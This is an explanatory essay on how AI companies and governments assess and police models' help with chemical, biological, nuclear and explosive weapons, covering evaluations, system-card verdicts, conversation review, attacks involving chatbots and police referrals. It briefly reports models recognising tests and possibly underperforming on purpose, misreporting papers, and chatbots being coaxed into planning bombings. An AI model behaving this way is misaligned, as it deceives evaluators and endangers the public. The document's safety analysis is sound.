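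Suppose the chemist decides that one bottleneck is working out why a reaction has failed. The chemist could test this with a question about a harmless reaction that goes wrong for the same reason as a failed attempt to make a nerve agent, such as a student's attempt to make aspirin, because the answer key to a question about the nerve agent itself would help an attacker. The chemist also has to choose a format. Software can mark multiple-choice questions instantly, but with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. Open answers are more realistic, but a chemist has to mark them or write a marking scheme good enough for another model to use.

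A model's score means little without a human baseline, and the comparison depends on which people are tested. In a hypothetical test, novices with a search engine score 20 out of 100, professional chemists score 60 and the model alone scores 70. Although the model outscores the chemists, novices who use it might score only 35, because they ask vague questions and can't tell which answers are wrong. The model would then give novices an uplift of 15 points over a search engine, which can't be worked out from the model's own score.

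Testers need to find out the most the model can do. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version, one not trained to refuse. They also give it tools and time, because an attacker would. A newer difficulty is that models sometimes recognise a test and could do badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this in its weapons chapter. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Argon, Google's newest flagship, recognises tests much more often, and that the evidence on how much this matters is mixed.

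Finally, someone compares the score with a capability threshold. A low score is good evidence that a model is not dangerous, provided the testers really tried to get a high one, but a high score is much weaker evidence of danger because a real attack also takes materials, equipment and practice. The tests are therefore most useful for ruling danger out, and they become less useful for this as models improve. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its highest thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult", partly because the model was at or near the top of the tests meant to rule them out.

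### What Google does with a score

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the levels that the company compares test results with. A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale." In April, Google added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm, which seems to be where a dirty bomb belongs. Neither definition includes a number of deaths or a test score, so specialists have to decide what each means in practice.

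The framework covers only the other four hazards and sets no level for explosives, although the chemist would work with specialists in conventional explosives and the nuclear experts would join a team with "high-yield Explosives" in its name. There is therefore no published threshold for judging what an explosives specialist finds in a model.

Google also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level, so that it has warning before a model gets there. When a model reaches one, internal experts, and outside ones if needed, assess how close it is to the critical level. If they find that the danger is still distant, Google may raise the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test has become too easy, but it also means that the people who respond to an alert can change the threshold that triggered it.

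Google can still release a model that has reached a level if it judges that the safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. For the critical level, it also requires a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough to release. A governance body inside the company makes the decision, and the chemist advises that body but has no veto.

Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. This is a good rule, because if a company compared each model only with the one before, every increase could look small while the total grew large. But in deciding whether to release a model, Google may also consider what other public models can do. If a competitor's model is equally capable and less well protected, then under Google's framework the added risk of releasing Gemini counts as low. That is true for any one company, but if every developer reasons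 this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

Google concluded in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that the model had not reached the critical level for these weapons. The model had accurate information but generally could not give complete enough instructions. The results for Argon, in October 2026, were less reassuring. Google compared it with both the critical and the tracked level and brought in outside testers. Mowshowitz reports that the summary of the whole assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds." His remark also covers hacking and other risks, so it doesn't by itself establish that Argon reached the level for weapons. He also complains that the 217-page report often gives scores with no way to tell what they mean.

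### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic has published a fuller account of how it reached one such decision. The company sorts models by two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 and below CB-2.

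The first half of that verdict is more tentative than it sounds. The card's summary states that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed chapter calls it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes. The chapter explains that Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had passed because it is generally more capable than earlier models that the company had already treated that way. This is a sound precaution, because wrongly deciding that a model lacks these capabilities could do much more harm than leaving some chemists and biologists without answers.

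Anthropic had reworded CB-2 a few months earlier. The May system card for Claude Opus 4.8 prints both versions. Under the old wording, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with experts, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model has to replace one of a small number (Anthropic's example is "hundreds") of world-leading specialists. The baseline for comparison is a team that has only the best AI models of 2023.

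Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes that its earlier verdicts would hold under either version. But the change lowers one requirement and raises the other. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that its judgement on CB-2 was much less clear than before. Significant uplift for a capable team is close to what the old wording described. The old wording also required damage far beyond COVID-19, so Mythos 5 might still have fallen below that threshold, but Anthropic would have had to give different reasons.

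The table lists the evidence on Mythos 5.1. The first five tests are automated, and the other three depend on people.

| Test | Relevant to | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | CB-1 | 0.80 counts as notable | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Experts averaged 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading the checks on DNA orders | CB-1 | All 10 pathogens for even "low concern" | 1 of 10 |
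| Designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | 57 skilled people | Above the 75th percentile |
| Predicting which virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | A specialised protein model | Better |
| Expert red-teaming | Both | Scale from 0 to 4 | Biology median 2; nobody gave a 4 |
| Red-teaming by Anthropic's science fellows | Both | Expert-style ratings | Plans marginally feasible |
| Crop disease exercise | Both | Specialists against generalists | Specialists slightly ahead |

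Anthropic intends to retire the DNA test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work. The image questions have a smaller problem, which is that scores changed when Anthropic updated the software that runs them. Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. Differences of a few hundredths between models evidently mean very little. The gap between any of the models and the experts' average is far too large for the update to explain.

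The two automated CB-2 tests came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, and used unpublished data, so the model can't have memorised the answers. In one, an RNA test, the model had to study some sequences with measured scores, predict the scores of others and design better ones. Since 2018, Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market. The other test involved a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The model had to predict which altered versions of the virus's shell would still hold together.

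Mythos 5.1 did well on both tests, but Anthropic regards them as "necessary but insufficient" signs of CB-2 capability. Failure would have counted strongly against CB-2, since a model that failed could hardly replace a leading scientist. Because passing left the question open, Anthropic turned to people to answer it. The verdict might have been the opposite if it had rested on these tests alone.

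### The experts' verdict

The red-teamers worked through catastrophic scenarios with a helpful-only version of the model and rated the help they got. On Anthropic's scale, a 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it resembles a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The experts considered most of the scenarios feasible. They found the model strong at reviewing literature and at logistics, but none of them rated it equal to a world-leading expert, which is roughly the level CB-2 requires.

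The weaknesses the specialists described decided the verdict. The model seldom produced a new idea and kept proposing the same design however they prompted it. It accepted whatever framing the user supplied, so its answers to weak questions were also weak. It reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it, then readily changed its plan. Reviewers found that some of its figures were guesses and others were wrong by a factor of ten or more. It almost never invented a citation but sometimes misreported what a paper had found. Users who didn't know the field missed errors that experts caught, and carried them into the next step.

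This is a persuasive argument against CB-2, because a model is not much use as a substitute for a scarce expert if it takes such an expert to notice its mistakes. The argument also supports Anthropic's decision to use human testers, since an automated test with a fixed answer can't show whether a model would have talked its user out of a bad plan.

The crop disease exercise suggests the opposite. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired five PhD biologists with people skilled at using AI models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine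 participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

Generalists using Mythos 5.1 almost made up for their lack of specialist training, which is uncomfortably close to the definition of CB-2. But a specialist in plant disease isn't necessarily one of the few hundred best in the world, and only five teams took part. All of them used the model, so the exercise can't separate its help from the participants' own ability. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that generalists largely closed the gap and that specialists kept a modest edge by spotting details the model had missed.

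The red-teamers used an unfinished version of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat worse than the finished model's. The evidence that kept the model below CB-2 therefore came from a version that was probably weaker in the respects that mattered. Anthropic observed similar faults in the finished model but concedes that the difference modestly lowers its confidence.

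### What outside reviewers objected to

Independent reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. Their main complaint was that this conclusion depends so heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. The chemical part of the conclusion came from three people. Two thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond a textbook or a simple web search.

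With three raters, the choice between median and mean can affect the result more than the model does. If the two favourable ratings were both 3 and the other was 0, the median is 3 and the mean is 2, and one more chemist could change either. Such a split also suggests that the chemists tried different things or had different ideas of what counts as help. Asking more chemists would narrow the uncertainty, but having them all rate the same conversations would be at least as useful, because it would show how much of the disagreement was about the model.

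The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated what Mythos 5.1 can do. Anthropic allowed it two hours of computing work and a million tokens, which the reviewers valued at about $50, while the human participants had two to three hours of expensive professional time. An attacker with millions of dollars would spend more. Anthropic's own results lend the suspicion some support, because the model improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. The reports may have helped more than the extra time, so a fair check would increase only the budget until the scores level off.

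Their last objection was about independence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Mythos 5.1's capacity to automate AI research, but Anthropic disclosed no comparable outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Dyno graded the RNA designs and external experts joined the red-teaming, but each saw only part of the evidence. Only Anthropic assessed the evidence as a whole and reached the verdict. The company does not appear to have replied publicly.

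Anthropic's testers do not make the final decision about a model either. For Opus 4.6, a separate internal team criticised the testers' report, and then the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the determination. This guards against a single specialist's mistake, but it does not remove the interest that everyone at the company has in releasing the model.

The verdict on Mythos 5.1 made less practical difference than one would expect from the effort behind it. Anthropic applied the same expanded restrictions on dual-use biology as it had to Mythos 5, though it had judged both models to be below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* reasonably concludes that developers should add warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which bottlenecks a model makes easier to overcome. Anthropic is prudent to act before a model crosses a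 threshold, but nobody outside the company can predict when it will do so or object if it doesn't.

### Chemistry, radiation and the attention biology gets

All five automated tests of Mythos 5.1 concern biology. For chemistry, the determination relies mainly on the three red-teamers, two of whom seem to have rated the model above the biologists' median. Given these ratings, it is odd that chemistry has no automated test, though three opinions on different scenarios don't prove that the model is better at chemical weapons than at biological ones.

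Anthropic's earlier cards from 2026 have the same imbalance. The February card for Opus 4.6 has less than a page on chemical, radiological and nuclear risk combined, and about twelve pages on biology. The internal teams that evaluated that model included one for biology and one for hacking, but none for chemistry. The May card for Opus 4.8 has less than a page on chemistry and about eleven on biology, with no heading for radiological and nuclear risk. For Opus 5, in July, Anthropic did no dedicated chemical red-teaming.

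Page counts are a crude measure, and a company might reasonably publish less about nerve agents than it knows. Biological weapons could also kill far more people than chemical ones, and the CB-2 threshold reflects this. It covers weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, which has killed more than seven million people by official counts. The 1988 gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, among the deadliest in history, killed up to about 5,000. A new chemical weapon would have to be over a thousand times worse to qualify, so CB-2 covers almost no chemical weapons in practice.

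A chemist's tests would be most useful for CB-1, which covers known weapons and people with modest training, who mostly lack laboratory skill.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines its capability thresholds, covered all four chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards, and the company judged Opus 4.6 against a level called CBRN-4. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February dropped the radiological and nuclear thresholds and kept the chemical and biological ones. Anthropic's usage policy and its nuclear classifier still apply, but under the new scaling policy no result on a nuclear test would cross a weapons threshold, so Anthropic has much less reason to run such tests or publish the results.

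The omission is defensible for each hazard taken separately, since a dirty bomb would probably kill few people and building a nuclear weapon requires a state's industrial capacity. Despite the same facts, Google has kept both hazards in its framework, with the tracked level for lesser harms, and is advertising for people to test for them. That seems the better choice, because tests cost little compared with training a model, and a company that stops testing can't find out when its reasons for stopping no longer hold.

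### Exam scores and laboratory skill

Everything so far assumes that a model's test scores are some guide to what a person could do with it. The best evidence on this is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and had them attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

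Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models appeared to make no difference. Yet leading models of that period already scored well above expert virologists on the image questions that Anthropic uses, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have expected the novices with AI to do much better than they did.

The faults that the red-teamers found in Mythos 5.1 suggest one reason. A novice has to describe what went wrong before a model can explain it, and has to notice when the explanation doesn't fit. Some of the work also takes manual skill that can't be learned by reading. An exam taken by the model alone measures none of these abilities. In the invented chemistry test earlier in this section, the model scored 70 but its novice users scored 35.

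The trial is weaker evidence of safety than the headline figures suggest, because so few people in either group finished. By a simple calculation, AI's true effect on the completion rate could be anywhere from a drop of about nine percentage points to a rise of six, which would nearly double the rate. The researchers would have needed roughly 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%.

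Results on the separate tasks suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five, with the largest gap in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models most likely helped people get part of the way but rarely to the end.

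The trial used models from mid-2025, several generations behind Mythos 5.1 and Argon, and nobody has published a comparable trial with the models of 2026. It also tested novices, so it bears on CB-1 and hardly at all on CB-2, where the user would be a trained scientist who can catch the model's mistakes. Because the trial covered biology, a developer can't assume that the result carries over to chemistry, where the procedures fail for different reasons and a novice's mistake may be more dangerous to the novice. In a chemical version, the participants could try to make a harmless drug that chemists consider about as difficult to make as a chemical weapon.

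## Specialists who review live conversations

Once people are using a model, its developer can read what they ask. In July 2026 Anthropic advertised two jobs that involve reading these requests. *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) covers chemical weapons and bombs, and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) covers dirty bombs and nuclear weapons. Both offered $245,000 to $285,000 a year, the same as the policy manager's job.

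The two listings are nearly identical. The analyst would "read real model interactions" and decide quickly whether a user is doing harmless research or trying to cause harm. The analyst would also investigate possible violations, document the evidence, work with engineers to improve the detection tools and tell the policy team about gaps in the rules. Analysts share on-call duty with the rest of the policy and enforcement teams, presumably because threats can arise outside working hours. Anthropic warns applicants that they may have to read violent, sexual or disturbing material.

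Both jobs require experience in content moderation or similar work. Anthropic also asks for a degree or professional experience in a relevant scientific field, or both, and prefers but does not require expertise in weapons defence. A chemistry graduate who had moderated a social network could therefore qualify without having studied explosives. That makes sense for a job that involves so much reading, but such an analyst would depend heavily on the policy manager's written rules and might not notice when those rules were wrong.

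The 32 openings that Axios counted at Anthropic that month also included posts on financial scams and cybercrime. Axios paraphrased a company spokesperson as saying that the titles "name the exact harm" because Anthropic needs them to attract suitable applicants. This is believable, since a health physicist looking for work is unlikely to search for "enforcement analyst", but a title that includes "nuclear harms" is also more likely to alarm other readers.

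### From an alert to a changed rule

Suppose a user who says he is a farmer asks Claude how to store fertiliser safely, and why a warehouse full of it exploded in Beirut in 2020. He then asks what would happen if he treated the fertiliser in a particular way. A classifier flags the conversation late on a Saturday. (The case is invented, but the steps follow the duties in the listings.)

The analyst on call first decides which alerts can wait. Because weapons requests are rare, most alerts are false, and reading every one from the beginning would delay the urgent ones. The analyst looks for a named target, a date, or a sign that the user already has what he needs. The farmer has mentioned no target or date, but he has the fertiliser, so the analyst opens the case that night.

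During the investigation, the analyst reads the whole conversation. A general moderator would probably worry about the Beirut question, since it mentions an explosion that killed many people, and skim the last question, which contains no alarming words. A chemist would skim the Beirut question, because the causes of that disaster are in safety guidance that farmers ought to read, and worry about the last one. The treatment in the last question would do nothing for a crop and would make storage less safe, so the chemist would wonder why a farmer wanted to know about it.

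The chemist also checks Claude's answer. If it was wrong or too vague to use, the user gained nothing, though the user's intentions may still matter. If it was correct and detailed, the safeguards have failed, and the engineers need to know, whoever the user is.

The analyst then finds the explanation in earlier conversations on the account. Two days before, the farmer had pasted in a supplier's leaflet that warns against this treatment and asked why. The analyst closes the case without taking action.

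Without the leaflet or another good reason for the question, Anthropic might have warned the farmer or limited his account. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the company may also require an official ID and a selfie from a "small subset" of users whose accounts it has flagged. If the farmer had asked the same forbidden question five times with a different cover story each time, a ban would have been reasonable. If he had named a building and a day, the analyst would have had to raise the question of calling the police.

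Even a case closed without action can improve the safeguards. The analyst reports that the rules treat questions about past accidents as suspicious, and the policy manager adds storage and past disasters to the list of permitted subjects. Engineers then retrain the classifier on new examples. The chemist would want these to include the farmer's last question twice, once with an innocent reason and once without, because the question's wording alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

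Analysts who review alerts learn much more about false alarms than about missed threats, because they see only the conversations that the classifier flagged. To find missed threats, they have to sample unflagged conversations, nearly all of them from innocent people, or work backwards from an attack that has already happened.

### Bombers who consulted a chatbot

Explosives need this kind of review more than the other hazards. Some of the ingredients are sold to the public, the instructions are old, and making a bomb takes far fewer difficult steps than making a nerve agent. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a filter hinders an attacker much less when there are only a few steps. The best warning may be a series of ordinary questions from one person, which a filter that judges one answer at a time can easily miss.

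On 1 January 2025 a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself moments before the explosion. Seven people had minor injuries, according to The Media Line's *Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Linked to Suspect’s Use of ChatGPT*. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about quantities of explosive and where to buy fireworks. According to MS NOW's *New Year’s incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror*, he also asked how to get round the laws on buying the materials. The sheriff called it "the first incident that I'm aware of on U.S. soil" in which someone used ChatGPT to help build a device.

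TRT World's *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast* reports that officials did not disclose what ChatGPT had told the soldier about explosives or firearms. OpenAI said that its systems provide publicly available information and warn against illegal activity. If so, he probably saved some time but learned little he could not have found with a search engine. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, though, and outsiders can't check it without seeing ChatGPT's answers.

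A chemist would not have had much advantage over a general moderator in this case, because judging a question about where to buy fireworks takes no knowledge of chemistry. The warning sign was the combination of quantities, purchases and ways round the law, which an experienced police officer would have recognised as quickly as a chemist.

Chemistry mattered more in the car bombing outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The 25-year-old bomber died and injured four other people. In a criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice, the FBI said that records from an AI chat program showed the bomber researching how to make powerful explosions. Officials did not name the program. They also alleged that the accomplice had sent the bomber about 180 pounds of bomb ingredients, but the accused man died in custody that June, before the allegation could be tested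 at trial.

Other bombers had built similar devices decades before chatbots existed, so the general method was public. A chatbot could still have helped by correcting a mistake or explaining which of several bad recipes would work, and a chemist reading the conversation could have judged whether it had helped. But if the FBI is right about the ingredients, the accomplice probably contributed more than the chatbot.

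A car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed more than a dozen people in November 2025. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*). An engineer in the group had also used YouTube, according to *Southport Inquiry*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics of evidence to a British public inquiry. It is unclear what ChatGPT provided that the YouTube videos did not.

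The inquiry, which followed the murder of three girls in the English town of Southport in 2024, received a list of more than 30 attacks and plots involving 11 AI models and over 70 deaths. The list, which includes a school stabbing in Finland, doesn't measure how many people died because of AI, since an attacker who consults a chatbot might well have gone ahead without it. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in October 2026, counts at least 11 plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It also describes Cambridge University interviews in which Boko Haram militants said they used chatbots to make their explosive devices more powerful. That is more worrying than the Las Vegas case, because people who already build bombs can tell good advice from bad.

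Filters alone don't prevent this kind of help. Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing.

### When to call the police

A reviewer who finds a real threat can close the account within minutes, but the person can still act on it. The hardest decision in the job is therefore whether to tell the police, and in the best-documented case OpenAI decided not to.

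In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it but did not report it. On 10 February 2026 she shot and killed eight people, then herself. Later that month O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" when it banned the account.

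After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released her name. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which drew on parts of her chat history, reported that she kept discussing firearms with the chatbot for months and also discussed homemade explosives. A ban that a user can evade with a new email address gives very little protection and may even hide the user from the reviewers who know the case. OpenAI has promised to get better at detecting banned users who return.

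OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referral before O'Leary wrote. Reviewers no longer expect a user to discuss the target, the means and the timing of an attack before they treat a conversation as a possible threat, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. Chemists can judge only the means, by saying whether a plan would work or whether the user understands what he is asking for, and they are no better than anyone else at telling a violent fantasy from an intention.

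Reviewers may also lack the authority to act on what they find. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that lawsuits over the shooting allege OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the reviewers understood the danger and more expertise would not have helped. Anthropic's job listings assign escalations to analysts but do not mention the police, so applicants couldn't tell who would decide whether to alert them.

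British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the case depends on a duty to warn that no court has yet applied to an AI company. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in a California federal court in November that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. The comparison seems strained for software that scans messages from hundreds of millions of people, but it is much less strained once an employee has read the conversation and found it alarming enough to close the account.

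A legal duty to report would also encourage companies to report doubtful cases, since they could be sued for staying silent but would rarely suffer for reporting too much. OpenAI already makes many reports. Brian Fishman, who heads its policy on strategic risks, told the Southport Inquiry that it had made more than 200 referrals about credible and imminent attack plans in the third quarter of 2026, according to Head Topics. There are no published figures on how many of these referrals were right. If one in 50 of the people referred would have attacked someone, 200 referrals would give the police a chance to prevent four attacks, but would also send them after 196 people who would not have hurt anyone.

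In September 2026, an American AI company told the FBI about a user who had discussed violent attacks and suitable weapons with its chatbot. The FBI passed this to the Hungarian police, who detained a 16-year-old boy in Győr, searched his home and took his phone and computer. 444's *Az FBI szólt a magyar rendőrségnek* (2026) reported that police questioned him on suspicion of threatening a terrorist act, and that he was apparently free while the case continued. The messages police quoted are frightening, and ignoring them would have been hard to defend, but they do not establish whether he would have acted on them.

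### Privacy and mistaken bans

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it sends conversations about plans to harm others to "a small team trained on our usage policies", which can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the police. Many people had not known that a stranger might read their conversations with a chatbot, and the reaction was furious, as Al-Sibai reported in the online magazine Futurism.

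Anthropic's privacy policy likewise lets it use people's data to investigate violations of its rules. Customers can normally opt out of having their conversations used for training, but not if Anthropic flags the conversations for safety review, according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas. So if the classifier wrongly flags the farmer, he loses privacy and some control over his data.

Since 8 July 2026, the same policy has allowed Anthropic to share personal data, including with the police, when it believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. This may differ little in practice from the previous version, which required Anthropic to "determine" that disclosure was necessary to protect someone's health and safety. That wording sounds stricter, but the previous version also allowed disclosure whenever the law permitted it. Neither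 version requires the danger to be imminent.

Anthropic is stricter when a government asks first, and requires valid legal process, such as a warrant or subpoena, except in an emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. It normally tells users about these requests unless the law forbids it or another exception applies, such as an emergency. Because the promise to tell users is about government requests, it may not cover a report that Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

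The July changes apply only to consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Businesses that build products on Claude have separate agreements, and when a government wants data about one of these customers, Anthropic generally refers the government to the customer first. An analyst who finds an alarming conversation in another company's app may not know who wrote it, and may need that company's help to find out.

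Wrongful bans are more common than wrongful reports to the police, though less harmful. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, and Anthropic reported 690,000 for the same months a year earlier. The 2026 total is about 63,000 bans a day, too many for analysts to review individually, so software must make nearly all of these decisions. Many of the bans are probably unrelated to weapons, because the total also includes people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it.

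Users appealed against 398,000 bans in those six months, and Anthropic reversed 42,000. That is about one in nine of the appeals but only 0.4% of all the bans. The true share of mistaken bans is probably in between, because some wrongly banned people never appeal and people who know they broke the rules have less reason to. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic granted only 1,700 of 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. The higher rate in 2026 could mean that the software had become less accurate or the people handling appeals more generous.

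None of these figures separates weapons cases from spam. Anthropic publishes the number of reports it made about child sexual exploitation, 15,079 in the first half of 2026, but not the number it made to the police about violence. Publishing the number of weapons bans, appeals and reversals would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and it would show whether the analysts were mostly catching people planning bombings or mostly banning legitimate users, such as farmers, by mistake.

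Appeals are also where a specialist could most help people banned by mistake. Someone banned over a chemistry question has to convince a reviewer that the question was innocent. A chemist can check whether the explanation makes sense, while a reviewer who does not know the subject can only judge how honest it sounds. Neither of Anthropic's July listings mentions appeals among the analyst's duties.

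## Expertise moving from governments to AI companies

Few people outside an AI company can judge whether its chemist was right to call a question dangerous, unless a government also employs people who know the subject. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, a Federal News Network commentary of 29 October 2026, argues that the United States is weakening its government expertise. It proposes that any collective action on AI include rebuilding that expertise, starting now. The United States is a good place to check the argument because most of the leading developers are there and the government publishes its staff numbers.

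### What happened to the federal offices

In 2024 the Office of Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was already studying how AI could help people make dangerous chemical and biological materials, its head, Mary Ellen Callahan, told FedScoop. Congress broke up the office in a spending law of 30 April 2026 and distributed its work around the department.

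By then many of the staff had gone. Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* gives the number of civilian employees:

| Part of DHS | September 2024 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction | 223 | 200 | 137 |
| Science and Technology Directorate | 537 | 519 | 402 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 3,395 | 3,178 | 2,285 |
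| Whole department | 227,566 | 230,497 | 227,846 |

The weapons office shrank by 39% in eighteen months, while the department as a whole stayed the same size because immigration enforcement grew. Employees had good reason to look for other work, since the administration had proposed abolishing the office a year earlier. But the 86 people who left were not all weapons chemists, because much of the office's work was buying radiation detectors, training local responders and helping cities.

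The office had $409 million in 2025, and Congress transferred a total of about $374 million to other agencies, a drop of roughly 9%. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a post on his chemical security blog, thinks some of the transfers make sense. Border officers use the large radiation detectors, for example, so their agency may as well run them. He worries more that a civil-service coordinator now oversees work that an assistant secretary used to lead. For AI, this drop in rank is probably the greater loss, because a coordinator whose staff are scattered across several agencies is in a poor position to question a company about its chemical weapons tests.

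The agencies taking over the work have also shrunk. The Science and Technology Directorate, which took over the research, has lost a quarter of its staff since 2024. For 2027, the administration wants to move the old office's strategy and threat analysis to the cybersecurity agency, which has lost a third of its staff.

The White House also lost biosecurity expertise. Its team had as many as 30 people by the end of Joe Biden's presidency, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), but cuts early in Donald Trump's second term depleted it. By August the White House was trying to rebuild its defences against biological weapons, partly because officials feared that AI would make deadly pathogens easier to create.

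The national laboratories, which employ many of the country's nuclear weapons experts, are harder to judge because contractors run most of them and federal workforce data do not count contractors' scientists. The Energy Department dismissed a group of staff from the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, in February 2025 but took most of them back within days, so the dismissals are not evidence of a lasting decline. The doubts about NNSA's partnership with Anthropic come from a political dispute rather than a lack of physicists.

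### A small testing centre and its British counterpart

The main federal office for testing AI models is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor resigned after a few months.

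In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised the decision with two senior White House officials that month. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the same two men. One of the two men, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, had told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

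The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that critics of the move fear political appointees will soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen, in which case companies would take the centre more seriously, but the public would have less reason to believe it when it called a model safe.

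CAISI gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. Transformer also counts a loan, which brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million this year, and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both budget comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

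Neither government appears to publish how many chemists or biologists its institute employs, so these totals are only a rough guide to how many staff could assess a model's answer about nerve agents. The British institute also has no power to regulate, but its results are easier to find than CAISI's. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, although CAISI may have reported some privately.

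### What the companies pay

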